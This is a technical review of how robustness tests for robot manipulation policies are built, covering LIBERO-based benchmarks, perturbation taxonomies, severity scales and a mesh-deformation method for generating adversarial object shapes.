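# Object-centric robustness tests for robot manipulation policies: what a standard protocol would have to specify

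## How robot policies are tested, and what the usual tests miss

An object-centric robustness test measures how often a robot still completes a manipulation task when the object or its position differs slightly from usual. For example, the object might have a thicker handle, a heavier weight, a slicker surface or a new position on the table. Manipulation means moving things with an arm and a gripper, such as by grasping, placing, opening or inserting them. Researchers mostly report manipulation skill as a success rate on a fixed set of objects and scenes, and many systems now score close to 100% on the most popular set. That score doesn't measure how well a robot copes when the objects change. There appears to be no agreed standard for measuring this, although separate benchmarks and experiments already contain parts of one.

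### Policies, rollouts and success rates

A robot policy is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns a robot's observations into actions. The observations are typically camera images and readings from the arm's joints, and the actions are small movements of the gripper. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which also take a written instruction such as "pick up the alphabet soup and put it in the basket". At time step $t$, the policy $\pi$ draws an action $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, \ell)$, given the current observation $o_t$ and the instruction $\ell$. Engineers commonly train such a policy by imitation, where a person steers the arm by remote control and the network learns to reproduce the recorded actions.

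A rollout is one attempt by a policy at one task. It runs from a start state to success, failure or a time limit, and an automatic check determines which. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulated tabletop benchmark in which the check is a list of logical conditions, such as In(soup, basket) or Open(drawer), and the rollout ends as soon as all of them hold.

The success rate is the number of successful rollouts divided by the total number of rollouts. In a typical case, *NF-VLA* (2026) reports 1,967 successes in 2,000 rollouts (50 for each of 40 LIBERO tasks), a success rate of 98.35%. Eleven of the 33 failures were on two tasks with drawers, which the single percentage doesn't show. Each rollout is also scored only as a success or a failure, so one in which the gripper drops a can and picks it up again counts as much as a clean one. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026)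 therefore examines successful rollouts for worse behaviour under changed conditions, which the success rate may mask.

### How a simulator represents an object

Running 2,000 one-minute rollouts on a physical arm would take more than 33 hours, and someone would have to reset the table after each one. Most testing therefore happens in a simulator, a program that tracks the position and speed of every body, calculates how forces and contacts change them, and renders the images a camera would capture.

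The simulator usually stores an object's surface as a triangle mesh, which consists of a list of points (the vertices) and a list of which three points form each triangle (the faces). A box needs 8 vertices and 12 triangles, but a detailed bottle may need thousands. A mesh is watertight if its triangles close up without holes, so that every point in space lies either inside or outside the object. Mass, friction and any joint limits are stored separately from the mesh.

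In a shape test, the object's mesh determines both the sensory input and the physical interaction, as Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*. Moving a few vertices of a handle outwards changes both the camera image and the places where the gripper's fingers touch. But simulators often calculate contact on a simplified copy of the mesh, cut into convex pieces, as Goel and colleagues did in their insertion experiments. A shallow dent could then appear in the image but be missing from the physics, so testers have to state which mesh they used for the image and which for contact.

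### LIBERO and its ceiling

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study lifelong learning, meaning whether a robot that learns tasks one after another can carry over what it knows and keep its earlier skills. LIBERO has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Later papers mostly use 40 of these tasks, in four suites of ten. In every Spatial task, the robot must put a bowl on a plate, and the table holds two identical bowls that differ only in position. In the Object suite, the robot picks up and places a different item in each task. In the Goal suite, the objects and their layout stay the same while the goal changes. The Long suite has tasks with more steps.

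Scores on these suites are bunched near the top. *Beyond Which* (2026) includes a comparison table of 13 methods, eleven of which average above 94%, with the best at 98.9%. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six released systems three times each on all 40 tasks and got averages between 96.52% and 98.10%. Several gaps between systems next to each other in the ranking were smaller than the variation between runs of one system, so a ranking based on these results would be partly noise. When the cameras, lighting and layouts were changed, the scores of the same six systems spanned 14.62 points.

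Not every policy scores near the ceiling on LIBERO. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports 74.4% for a reasoning model trained on LIBERO alone. Scores for the same policy also vary between papers. The VLA π0 averages 94.2% in the table in *Beyond Which* and 63.8% in the unperturbed baseline of *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a robustness benchmark from October 2026. The second figure covers only eight of the tasks, and the trained weights or settings may differ too. Wang and colleagues say such discrepancies usually come from different checkpoints (saved versions of the network), prompts, software wrappers, trial counts and rules for ending a rollout.

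Policies can score very well on LIBERO by staying close to what the demonstrations contain, because its test tasks are almost identical to its training tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier robustness extension, compares the two sets and finds the same instructions, objects, surroundings and success checks. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts the paper describes as too small to see. *APT* (2026) accordingly treats its own score of 96.1% as evidence that the policy can still do its training tasks, not as evidence of generalisation. LIBERO was designed to measure the transfer of knowledge between tasks, and the problem arose when it was used as a general league table.

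### Three failures in high-scoring systems

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* starts from three observations of systems that do well on LIBERO. When the researchers replaced the target object or removed it, the arm still carried out the original grasp. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless text, the arm followed almost the same path. When they moved the target, the gripper still went to where the object had usually been in training.

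Zhou and colleagues had described the same behaviour in more detail a year earlier. A policy told to pick up the salad dressing grasped a can of alphabet soup that stood in the dressing's place, and when nothing was there it closed the gripper on air. The instruction "fdsgfdsgsd" produced the normal salad-dressing routine. The researchers also moved objects by increasing distances. Success for π0 and for OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, fell to zero once the shift exceeded 0.2 units, while π0.5, a newer relative of π0, still had some success up to roughly 0.4. If the units are metres, as is normal in LIBERO's simulator, 0.2 is twenty centimetres, a large move on a tabletop, although the accompanying text calls it a "small offset".

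Zhou and colleagues concluded that the policies rely on rote memorisation of action sequences and layouts. But *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, from the same university, cautions that such qualitative observations "do not by themselves establish memorization" as the cause.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the possible causes in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, and their results suggest that the caution is right. They took six VLAs and five tasks from the Object suite, swapped the positions of the target and another object, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six closed almost exclusively at the old place. π0.5 mostly did so too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 rollouts. They then left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. Three policies still went to the scene's original target, while the π0 family mostly went to the spot where the newly requested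 object had stood in its own training scenes. Reaching for an old position therefore has at least two causes, since the scene triggers the familiar movement in some policies and the instruction triggers it in others.

In π0.5, the network's attention for the object's name followed the object to its new place. Zhang and colleagues then blocked, one at a time, the two routes by which the instruction can influence the action. By a stricter count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 rollouts. Blocking the route through the image cut this to 0, and blocking the direct route from words to action raised it to 64. The policy had located the object at least some of the time, but a learned habit outweighed that information. "Memorisation" is a poor name for this, since the correct information was present and in use. A robustness test can record that success fell after an object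 was moved, but explaining why takes an experiment like this one.

### Robustness, new tasks and the worst case

Papers in this field use "robustness" and "generalisation" loosely, but the two must be distinguished before either can be scored. Robustness here means success at the same goal under changed conditions. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* accordingly defines a perturbation as a controlled change that preserves the task's objective and its success check. Zhou and colleagues describe a failure to generalise to a new task, in which a policy could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when given a single instruction to do both in sequence. Because the goal is new, this failure does not belong in a robustness score, even though *LIBERO-PRO* includes task changes among its perturbation types.

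Of the changes behind the three failures above, only moving the soup can is a proper perturbation under a strict reading of the definition, because the task can still be done. Removing the can makes success impossible for any policy, and a meaningless instruction no longer states a goal. Those two tests are useful as diagnostics, but no one should average their success rates with the others.

Robustness itself comes in an average and a worst-case form. Let $A$ be the set of perturbations that a test allows, $D$ a distribution over that set, and $\mathrm{SR}(\pi,p)$ the success rate of policy $\pi$ under perturbation $p$. Then

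$$S_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{p\sim D}\,[\mathrm{SR}(\pi,p)], \qquad S_{\text{worst}} = \min_{p\in A}\,\mathrm{SR}(\pi,p).$$

Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time on each of 99 handle shapes and 10% of the time on a hundredth. If all 100 shapes are equally likely, its average success rate is 94.15% and its worst-case rate is 10%. The average may be the better guide for a household robot that meets a different screwdriver every day, but it is useless for a factory where every screwdriver has the hundredth shape.

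### Tests centred on the object

A test is object-centric when it changes the manipulated object itself. If a screwdriver's handle is made slightly thicker, for example, the instruction, camera, lighting and table stay the same, but the fingers meet the handle at different points and may close on a slope instead of parallel sides. Goel and colleagues show this kind of failure on a physical robot with a screwdriver, a bottle and a USB plug. The policies handled the ordinary versions, but with modestly deformed copies the robot chose a bad grasp, let the object slip, or pushed the plug against the socket so that it turned in the gripper.

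Changing an object's shape does not always make a policy fail. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) swapped objects for differently shaped ones of the same category and found 90.7% success with a bowl that could be gripped in much the same way. Success dropped sharply when the new shape required different contact, as in a task with a soup can. This suggests that the size of a change is a poor predictor of its effect unless one also knows which part of the object changed.

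The common robustness suites rarely vary an object's shape or mass, and neither property appears in the following three sources. LIBERO-Plus, which supplied the changed conditions for Wang and colleagues, has 10,030 perturbed task instances that vary the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instructions, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout. *LIBERO-PRO* changes objects' colour, texture and size. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a good manipulation benchmark needs and lists five kinds of variation: object placement, number of objects, texture, lighting and camera pose.

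The idea of a general framework for such tests comes from Goel and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their method, Geometric Red-Teaming, is named after the red teams in cybersecurity that attack a system to find its weak points. It treats the policy as a black box. A search program bends the object's mesh by moving a few chosen points, runs the policy on the result in simulation, keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates and varies them again. A CrashShape is a plausible shape that cuts the policy's normal success rate by more than half. The method found such shapes for grasping, opening drawers and inserting plugs. With one 3D-printed plug, a real arm's success rate fell from 90% to 22.5%.

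Goel and colleagues aim to build a "general purpose framework for structured, object-centric robustness evaluation". NIST took part in the work, but that does not make the framework a standard. The method searches for object shapes that make one particular policy fail. It will generally find different shapes for different policies, so the two policies' results are not directly comparable.

### What a protocol has to fix

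Yang and colleagues ask for a classification of tasks, a set of variations, measures more detailed than success or failure, and a check of simulated results against real ones. The list below adds requirements inferred from mismatches between existing experiments.

- The perturbations: which properties of the object may change, and how far.
- The constraints that keep a changed object plausible and the task possible. Without them a test can defeat every policy with a handle wider than the gripper opens.
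- The tasks and the objects. Picking up a bottle leaves room for error that plugging in a USB connector does not.
- The rule for selecting test cases, which may be a fixed list, a random draw or a search. A shape found by searching for failure is likely to be harder than one drawn at random, so their scores do not mix.
- The score, including how a policy's success on the unchanged object enters into it.
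- The number of trials. Goel and colleagues gave each printed object 20 grasp attempts, which makes every single attempt worth five percentage points.
- Physical checks, because simulated contact and friction are approximations.
- Rules on training data. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* keeps 8 of LIBERO's 40 tasks for evaluation and releases perturbed versions of the other 32 for training; a policy trained on the perturbed test objects themselves would need a separate table.

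## What may be changed: the space of perturbations

Two laboratories can compare robustness scores only if they made the same kinds of change to the same degree. Published test suites use labels such as "layout", "environment" or "object attributes" for their changes, but the same label means different things in different suites. A protocol therefore needs to define what counts as a perturbation before listing specific ones.

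### A perturbation as an operation on a task

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* writes a task as $\mathcal{T}=(\ell,e,\mathcal{G})$. Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $e$ is the configuration of the environment, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the success test, which returns 1 for a successful rollout. In this notation, a perturbation is an operator $\phi$ with parameters $\eta$ that leaves $\mathcal{G}$ as it was:

$$\phi(\mathcal{T};\eta) = (\ell',\,e',\,\mathcal{G}), \qquad \text{where } \ell' \text{ means the same as } \ell.$$

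An operator is a kind of change, such as scaling the bottle's width, and its parameters set the amount, such as a factor of 1.2. Repeating a test requires both. The 42 operators in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* keep the same meaning in every task, but the affected objects, magnitudes and directions vary by task, so the operators' names alone are not enough to rebuild the test.

The environment $e$ has to include the robot's sensors and motors as well as the scene, because a blurred lens or a delayed motor command does not change the scene. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) describes an environment partly through two functions that help classify such cases. The first turns the state of the world into an image, and the second turns a state and an action into the next state. Blur alters the first function. Extra weight in a bottle alters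 the outcome of the second, because the same push now moves the bottle less.

A perturbation can change the goal even if the formula for $\mathcal{G}$ stays the same. Suppose a lifting task succeeds when the centre of a bottle is more than 10 cm above the table. A 15 cm bottle standing on the table has its centre at 7.5 cm. If a tester stretches the bottle to 21 cm, its centre rises to 10.5 cm and the rollout succeeds before the arm has moved. A protocol that allows shape changes should therefore define success relative to the object, for example by the gap between its base and the table. This requirement is an inference from the definition.

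### Changes that need a new movement, and changes that do not

Gao and colleagues classify a change by its effect on what the policy receives and on what it has to do. They compare the original task with the changed one and apply three tests:

- The change is visual if the distribution of initial camera images differs.
- It is semantic if the instruction differs.
- It is behavioural if an expert policy, meaning one that completes the task, would have to act differently.

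A change can pass one, two or all three tests, which gives seven possible combinations. Of the taxonomy's 22 axes, or groups of similar changes, four are purely visual, five purely semantic and two purely behavioural. Another five are visual and behavioural, four are semantic and behavioural, one is visual and semantic, and one is all three.

Painting a mug red is a purely visual change, because the old grasp still works. Making the mug's handle narrower is both visual and behavioural, because the fingers must close further before they touch it. Gao and colleagues put size and shape on an axis called Morphed Objects. They put mass, friction and fragility on another called Hidden Object, which is purely behavioural because these properties don't show in a camera image. Joint stiffness is not among their examples, but it fits the same definition, since a stiff drawer looks the same as a loose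 one.

Some perturbations change hidden properties, such as an object's weight. An expert that knows a bottle is heavy would grip it harder from the start, but a policy that receives only images has no evidence of the weight until the bottle starts to slip. It can either react late or grip everything hard. Gao and colleagues say that their categories could be extended to touch and sound. A protocol would therefore have to record each policy's sensors, because a force sensor makes a hidden property observable at the moment of contact.

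The behavioural test also has no sharp boundary. Many grippers close until they meet resistance, so a handle one millimetre narrower needs no new command. Whether a shape change is behavioural depends on how large it is, the gripper and the task, so the name of the axis alone cannot settle it. A practical check would be to replay the movement that worked on the unchanged object. If the replay still succeeds, the change did not require a new movement.

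*LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes a similar check, though the researchers ran it to study recovery. After disturbing a rollout, they replayed actions recorded in an undisturbed one. With π0.5, the replay succeeded in 98.8% of rollouts each when the camera's view was temporarily blocked and when the lighting changed. It succeeded in none when the target object was moved.

A protocol must score the two kinds of change separately, because a policy can pass the visual ones without responding to the scene at all. A policy that replays one memorised movement might succeed 98% of the time on the unchanged task, 98% after a colour change and 10% after a shape change that needs a new movement. The same policy would average 80.4% in a test with eight colour changes and two shape changes, but 27.6% in a test with two colour changes and eight shape changes.

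Trained policies show a milder version of the same pattern. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate descendant of OpenVLA, succeeded in 94.2% of rollouts when an object's appearance changed. Its success rate averaged about 36% across the four suites when the target started in a different position. But the rate stayed at about 91% when the target's size or proportions changed, perhaps because the old grasp still worked on the resized objects.

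The taxonomy covers more than perturbations as defined above. Its Noun Grounding axis changes "pick carrot" to "pick knife", and its Action Verbs axis changes "pick bottle" to "rotate bottle". Both changes set a new goal, so they don't count toward a robustness score.

### Where the change enters the control loop

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, divide the space by the point at which a disturbance enters the loop between robot and world. Their benchmark has 22 perturbations in five domains:

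- Vision has ten, including blur, image compression and a shifted camera.
- Language has four, such as typing errors and added irrelevant clauses.
- Proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joints and hand position, has three.
- Action has three: noisy, delayed and dropped commands.
- Environment has two, which are extra objects on the table and changed "object dynamics".

Each perturbed rollout contains one perturbation at one of three strengths and is paired with an unperturbed rollout of the same task from the same starting state. Across 40 tasks and five random seeds, this makes 13,200 perturbed rollouts and 200 unperturbed ones per policy.

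This division suits an engineer who wants to know which component to repair. If success drops sharply only when commands arrive late, retraining the vision system is unlikely to help. The division is less informative about the object, because the environment domain groups a heavier bottle, which may need a firmer grip, with a stray cup on the table, which may not require the robot to act differently. The boundaries between domains are also less clear than their names imply, since four of the ten vision perturbations (brightness, shadow, camera shake and camera shift) alter the simulated scene, while the others alter the finished image.

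Only the object-dynamics perturbation changes a property of the manipulated object. It multiplies mass and friction by random factors, and at the strongest level both factors range from 0.5 to 2. Combining the two makes the result hard to interpret, as a little physics shows. If two fingers hold an object of mass $m$ from opposite sides, and the coefficient of friction is $\mu$, each finger has to press with at least

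$$F_{\min} = \frac{mg}{2\mu},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Doubling the mass and halving the friction quadruples the force needed. Doubling both leaves it unchanged. Two draws with equally large factors can thus differ fourfold in what they demand of the grip, and a single success rate for "object dynamics" averages over all of it. Mass and friction should be separate axes, with their combination as a third test if anyone wants one.

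The overall score in *LIBERO-MOR* weights all 22 perturbations equally, so vision accounts for 45% of it and object dynamics for 4.5%. A policy that failed every rollout with a changed mass or friction would lose at most 4.5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues state this weighting and advise readers to look at the separate results for the conditions that matter to them. An object-centric test has to require separate results for the object conditions.

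### When the change happens

Perturbations can also be classified by timing. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a static shift is in place before the rollout starts, and its settings stay fixed until the end. A runtime shift occurs while the policy is acting. Its operator is written $\phi^D(\mathcal{T};t,\tau_{0:t},\eta)$, where $\tau_{0:t}$ is the history of the rollout up to time $t$, and a trigger computed from that history determines when the change occurs. The benchmark has 22 static shifts, including a bowl in a new position, a resized object and a constant camera offset, and 20 runtime shifts, including a target that moves during the approach, a plate that moves after the grasp and a camera that temporarily cuts out.

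Triggering a change at a set stage of the task is fairer than triggering it at a fixed time step. If the plate always moved at step 50, a fast policy might already have finished and a slow one might not have picked anything up. But a policy that never grasps the object never encounters a change triggered after the grasp, and its run still counts as a failure under that change. A protocol therefore has to report the success rate on the unchanged task alongside every runtime result.

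The same change can have very different effects depending on whether it is made before or during a rollout. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested LingBot-VA, a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will develop. The policy succeeded in 56.7% of rollouts when the receiver (the plate, basket or other place where the object has to go) was in a new position from the start, and in 29.2% when the receiver moved during the rollout. Camera shifts had the opposite pattern, with 6.3% success when the shift was present from the start and 60.8% when it was introduced during the rollout.

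These figures do not show that runtime moves are harder in general. Almost all of the drop for the receiver comes from the Object suite, where success fell from 95% to zero. In the Spatial suite it rose slightly, from 75% to 80%. Each suite contributes only two tasks. π0.5 did better when the receiver moved during the rollout, averaging about 78% success over the four suites, compared with about 64% when the receiver had moved beforehand.

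The two camera tests also differ in duration, and perhaps in size, as well as in timing. The static offset lasts for the whole rollout, while the runtime perturbation starts later and may be a brief shake or a drift. To isolate timing, a protocol would have to apply the same displacement in both tests and keep it in place once it began.

In an object-centric test, the timing of a perturbation matters mainly for changes in position. A rigid handle does not change shape halfway through a task, although a bottle does get lighter as it empties. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also imposes the results of physical failures without simulating their causes. Its "drop" perturbation places the carried object at a reachable spot without simulating a fall, and its "grasp failure" perturbation holds the gripper open on the first attempt. These perturbations test whether a policy can recover, but not whether it would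 have dropped a heavy or slippery object.

### How much of the object current suites change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides its perturbations into seven factors and 21 components. It varies the surroundings extensively, with 950 background textures, 416 kinds of distracting object and camera distances up to twice the original, but it changes nothing about the manipulated object except its position and orientation.

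*LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has five levels, each adding changes to those of the level below. The first moves objects by small amounts, and the second moves them by larger amounts. The third rearranges the scene, for instance by swapping the target with a distractor. The fourth changes colour, texture and size and adds unseen objects and look-alikes. The fifth rewords the instruction.

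The table compares these suites on eight object properties. "Effect" uses the categories of Gao and colleagues, but the entries for joint stiffness and for identity under an unchanged instruction are inferred.

| Property of the object | Effect | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-X | LIBERO-MOR | LIBERO-Pro2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | visual, behavioural | no | only through new objects | no | static |
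| Size | visual, behavioural | no | yes | no | static |
| Mass | behavioural | no | no | with friction | no |
| Friction | behavioural | no | no | with mass | no |
| Joint stiffness | behavioural | no | no | no | no |
| Colour and texture | visual | no | yes | no | static |
| Position and orientation | visual, behavioural | yes | yes | no | static and runtime |
| Identity | visual, behavioural; also semantic if the instruction changes | no | yes | no | static |

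*LIBERO-MOR*'s scheme would class all eight as entering through the environment, so sorting by entry point cannot distinguish them. Neither *LIBERO-MOR* nor *LIBERO-Pro2.0* covers both geometry and physics. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* has static shifts for the shape of functional parts such as rims, for size and proportions, for the clearance of an opening, and for a different object of the same class, but it explicitly leaves mass, inertia, friction, stiffness and damping unchanged. *LIBERO-MOR* varies mass and friction, but not geometry or the stiffness of a drawer.

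The same gap existed before these suites. Gao and colleagues used their taxonomy to compare 15 earlier benchmarks, datasets and policy projects. In their table, twelve considered changes to an object's geometry, but only two considered its hidden properties. Their own real-robot benchmark also omits hidden properties.

Even when a suite changes the object, its category averages can hide the result. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* puts a resized object under "Condition", with blocked paths and moved plates, and a replaced target under "Environment", with clutter and tabletop texture. In the Object suite, replacing the target brought 15 of the 17 tested policies to 0%. The other two scored 20% and 75%, so the task was not impossible. π0.5 was among the 15 that fell to 0%, yet its average for the Environment category is 83.9%.

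The fourth level of *LIBERO-X* treats size as a visual attribute alongside colour, although a larger bowl may need a different grasp. It also includes targets of unseen categories. In one example, the instruction changes from placing a green bowl to placing the tomato sauce, which is a new goal and so not a perturbation as defined here. π0.5 succeeded on 7.2% of the cases with unseen objects and 28.9% of those with look-alikes. A protocol can accept a different bowl as a change of identity, as long as the instruction still uses the word "bowl" and the same success test applies, but replacing the bowl with a jar belongs in a separate test of new tasks.

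### What a severity level means

Severity is the stated strength of a perturbation, on a scale fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues publish exact values for all three of their levels. The camera moves by up to 1, 3 or 5 cm and turns by up to 5, 10 or 15 degrees. Commands arrive one, three or five steps late. The instruction gains one, two or three irrelevant clauses. A protocol should at least require such values to be published, so that others can repeat the test and dispute the scale.

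But level 2 on one of these axes need not be equivalent to level 2 on another, and Chen and colleagues describe their scales as specific to each family of perturbation. With the three levels pooled, the seven policies kept an average of 32.7% of their unperturbed success when part of the image was covered, and 69.7% when mass and friction were changed. The order might reverse with a wider range of masses or a smaller patch over the image, so these results do not show that policies handle changes in physics better than obstruction.

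Using the same multiplier on every axis would not help either. Doubling the weight of a 50 g bread roll hardly affects the arm, but doubling the width of a 5 cm handle makes it too wide for a gripper that opens to 8 cm.

Even on a single axis, severity levels may not form a scale. When Chen and colleagues withhold joint readings, the mildest level drops 10% of them and repeats the previous value, while the two stronger levels drop 50% and 100% and substitute zero. The step from mild to medium therefore changes the kind of fault as well as its amount, from slightly outdated readings to false ones.

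The ranges for mass and friction have a different flaw, which is that they overlap between levels. At the mildest level, mass and friction are each multiplied by a factor drawn log-uniformly between 0.8 and 1.25. At the strongest level, the range is 0.5 to 2, so about 32% of the draws for one factor fall inside the mildest range. If the two factors are independent, both fall inside it about one time in ten. Drawing from separate bands, such as 1.5 to 2 times the original mass, would remove the overlap. It would also separate heavier objects from lighter ones, which are usually easier to hold.

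Fei and colleagues instead defined difficulty by results. They ran four policies on their generated tasks and sorted the tasks into five levels by how often those policies succeeded. Level 3 for lighting and level 3 for camera angle are then at least roughly equally difficult for those four policies, but a level no longer corresponds to any physical amount of change. Wang and colleagues object in the *LIBERO-X* paper that averaging over models can introduce bias and is hard to interpret. The objection is reasonable, because if the four policies share a weakness, every task that exposes it would go into the top level, and a later policy without the weakness would do well on that level.

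The levels of *LIBERO-X* do not measure strength either, because each adds a different kind of change. Average success over five policies starts at 39.4% and falls by 9.8, 12.7, 5.5 and 3.2 percentage points from one level to the next. The 5.5-point drop at the level of object attributes is nearly a third of the roughly 17% success that remained, while the first step, to larger movements, removed a quarter. Because the changes accumulate across levels, the drop cannot be divided between colour, size and unfamiliar objects.

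A tester could set perturbation levels by how unusual a change is among real objects, so that the scale does not depend on any policy. This is an inference, since no source discussed here proposes it. For example, a tester could measure the handles of 200 screwdrivers and set the levels to cover the middle 50%, 90% and 99% of widths, then do the same for weight and surface friction. Changes at the same level would then be about equally rare on every axis, and anyone could check the widths and weights with callipers and scales. They would not necessarily be equally hard, however. A policy may easily handle a screwdriver of very rare weight, while a USB plug half a millimetre wider than usual may not fit its socket.

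## Describing a change of shape with a few numbers

A change of mass takes one number to describe and a change of position and orientation takes six, but a change of shape is harder to describe. A screwdriver mesh with 5,000 vertices has 15,000 coordinates, and changing them at random crumples the surface instead of producing a different screwdriver. A protocol needs a much shorter description from which every laboratory can rebuild the same deformed object. Geometric Red-Teaming uses a technique from computer graphics, where designers bend a model by dragging a few of its points.

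### From a few dragged points to a whole surface

The tester starts with a watertight mesh and marks some vertices as handle points, which will move, and others as anchor points, which will stay where they are. (A handle point need not be on the handle of a tool or mug.) The list of triangles stays the same, so the method can move the surface but cannot cut it or add a part.

Moving only the handle points would pull spikes out of the surface. Goel and colleagues therefore use the first stage of a mesh-editing method from *As-Plausible-As-Possible* (2023), which works on triangles instead of single vertices. Each triangle $f$ has a 3-by-3 matrix $J_f$, its Jacobian, which converts the edges of the original triangle into the edges of the deformed one. *PoseAlign* (2026), which uses the same representation, lists what the matrix can express: rotation, scaling and shear. If a bottle becomes 20%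 taller and the third axis points upwards, the triangles on its side have the Jacobian

$$J_f=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Jacobians describe edges, so they do not settle where the object is. Sliding the bottle across a table leaves every edge as it was. The anchor points supply the missing position. Neighbouring triangles can also conflict, because they share an edge and their Jacobians may give it two different lengths. The vertex positions are then a compromise, which the computer finds by solving

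$$V^*=\arg\min_V\;\lVert LV-\nabla^{T}\mathcal{A}J\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert K_aV-T_a\rVert^2. \qquad (1)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $V$ holds the unknown vertex positions, three coordinates per vertex, and $V^*$ is the solution.
- $J$ is the stack of Jacobians for all the triangles.
- $\nabla$ is the gradient operator, which calculates each triangle's Jacobian from the vertex positions. Its transpose $\nabla^T$ carries values from the triangles back to the vertices.
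- $\mathcal{A}$, the "mass matrix", contains the areas of the triangles, so that large triangles count for more. It has nothing to do with the object's weight.
- $L$, the cotangent Laplacian, compares each vertex with its neighbours, using weights that depend on the angles of the triangles.
- $K_a$ picks out the anchor points, $T_a$ gives their required positions, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the solution holds them there.

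The first term is zero when the mesh has exactly the Jacobians in $J$, and the second is zero when every anchor point is in place. Setting the derivative to zero turns the problem into a system of linear equations:

$$(L^{T}L+\lambda K_a^{T}K_a)\,V=L^{T}\nabla^{T}\mathcal{A}J+\lambda K_a^{T}T_a.$$

The matrix on the left depends on the original mesh and the anchor points but not on $J$. A program can therefore do the slow part of the calculation once and reuse the result for every deformation. *Neural Pose Representation Learning for Generating and Transferring Non-Rigid Object Poses* (2024) describes this reuse for a similar system.

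Equation 1 does not mention the handle points. They enter through a second calculation, which measures how far they are from their targets $T_h$:

$$\mathcal{L}_h=\lVert K_hV^*-T_h\rVert^2,$$

where $K_h$ picks out the handle points. The program begins with the Jacobians of the original mesh, solves for the vertices and measures this gap. It then works out how each entry of $J$ affects the gap, adjusts all the entries slightly in the direction that shrinks it, and solves again. This is gradient descent, and it continues until the handle points are near their targets. According to *DragD3D* (2023), which describes another mesh editor, adjusting Jacobians gives smoother results with less tangling than adjusting vertices directly.

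*As-Plausible-As-Possible* compares the iterative method with a simpler one that treats the handle points as extra anchors and solves equation 1 once. The single solve distorts the mesh, because the Jacobians keep their original values while the points move. With the iterative method, handle points may stop slightly short of their targets, so two laboratories that enter the same displacements but run different numbers of steps would get slightly different objects.

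Once the handle points are chosen, the search varies only their displacements along the three axes. Four handle points need 12 numbers instead of 15,000. Goel and colleagues scale each mesh to fit a unit cube before deforming it, so a displacement of 0.01 means 2 mm on a 20 cm screwdriver and 1 mm on a 10 cm plug. They then restore the original size and use the anchor points to align the new shape with the old one. Without this alignment, a test of a plug's shape might also change its position in the gripper.

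The anchor points hold well, though perhaps not perfectly. Goel and colleagues placed them densely on the connector head of a USB plug and compared the deformed plug with the original by Chamfer distance, which averages the distances between nearest points on two surfaces. It was 0.00019 at the head and 0.00079 over the whole plug. They left out the second stage of the published method, which uses an image-generating network to make shapes look more natural. Without that stage, one deformation takes 22 seconds on a graphics card.

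### Choosing the handle points

The displacements apply to a set of points, which must be chosen first. A person can choose them by hand, but Goel and colleagues consider that slow for large numbers of objects and likely to miss unintuitive failures. Their automatic method starts with a geometric heuristic that proposes candidate points. It draws 20,000 random points from the surface, finds the object's main axes, and looks for densely sampled points whose mirror images also lie near the surface. These supply about half the candidates, and the rest come from spreading points along each axis. The target is 25 candidates, and a last pass removes any that are too close together.

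A vision-language model, here OpenAI's GPT-4o, then chooses among the candidates in two stages. It first receives four views of the object with numbered points, along with the points' coordinates, proposes groups of handle points, and briefly describes what each group could change. It then ranks the groups by whether similar objects exist in the real world and how useful the change would be for attacking a grasping policy, and returns only the top group.

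For a bowl with 20 candidate points, the model proposed three groups: one to widen or narrow the rim, one to alter the side profile, and one to change the height or depth. Judging by the printed coordinates, the groups seem to fit these descriptions only loosely. The rim group includes point 5, which lies less than three-quarters of the way from the lowest candidate to the highest. The height group has only two points, one near the base and one on the opposite side of the rim. Raising that one rim point would probably tilt the rim rather than make the whole bowl taller. The side-profile group has four points, so it takes 12 numbers. Three of those points lie on the same half of the bowl, although the prompt had advised the model to keep the object symmetrical.

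Goel and colleagues report that the model's choices sometimes fail on manufactured parts such as USB connectors, probably because its training data contained few such parts. In those cases they choose by hand. The reply format printed in the paper has a field for handle points but none for anchor points, although the paper says the model can choose both.

The choice of points strongly affects the result. The table shows the average drop in performance on the worst shape found, as a percentage of performance on the nominal object.

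| Task and policy | Points chosen by hand | Points chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 63.4% | 76.3% |
| Opening a drawer | 98.9% | 61.9% |
| Inserting a plug, policy given positions | 74.0% | 67.4% |
| Inserting a plug, policy given a 3D scan | 71.7% | 77.7% |

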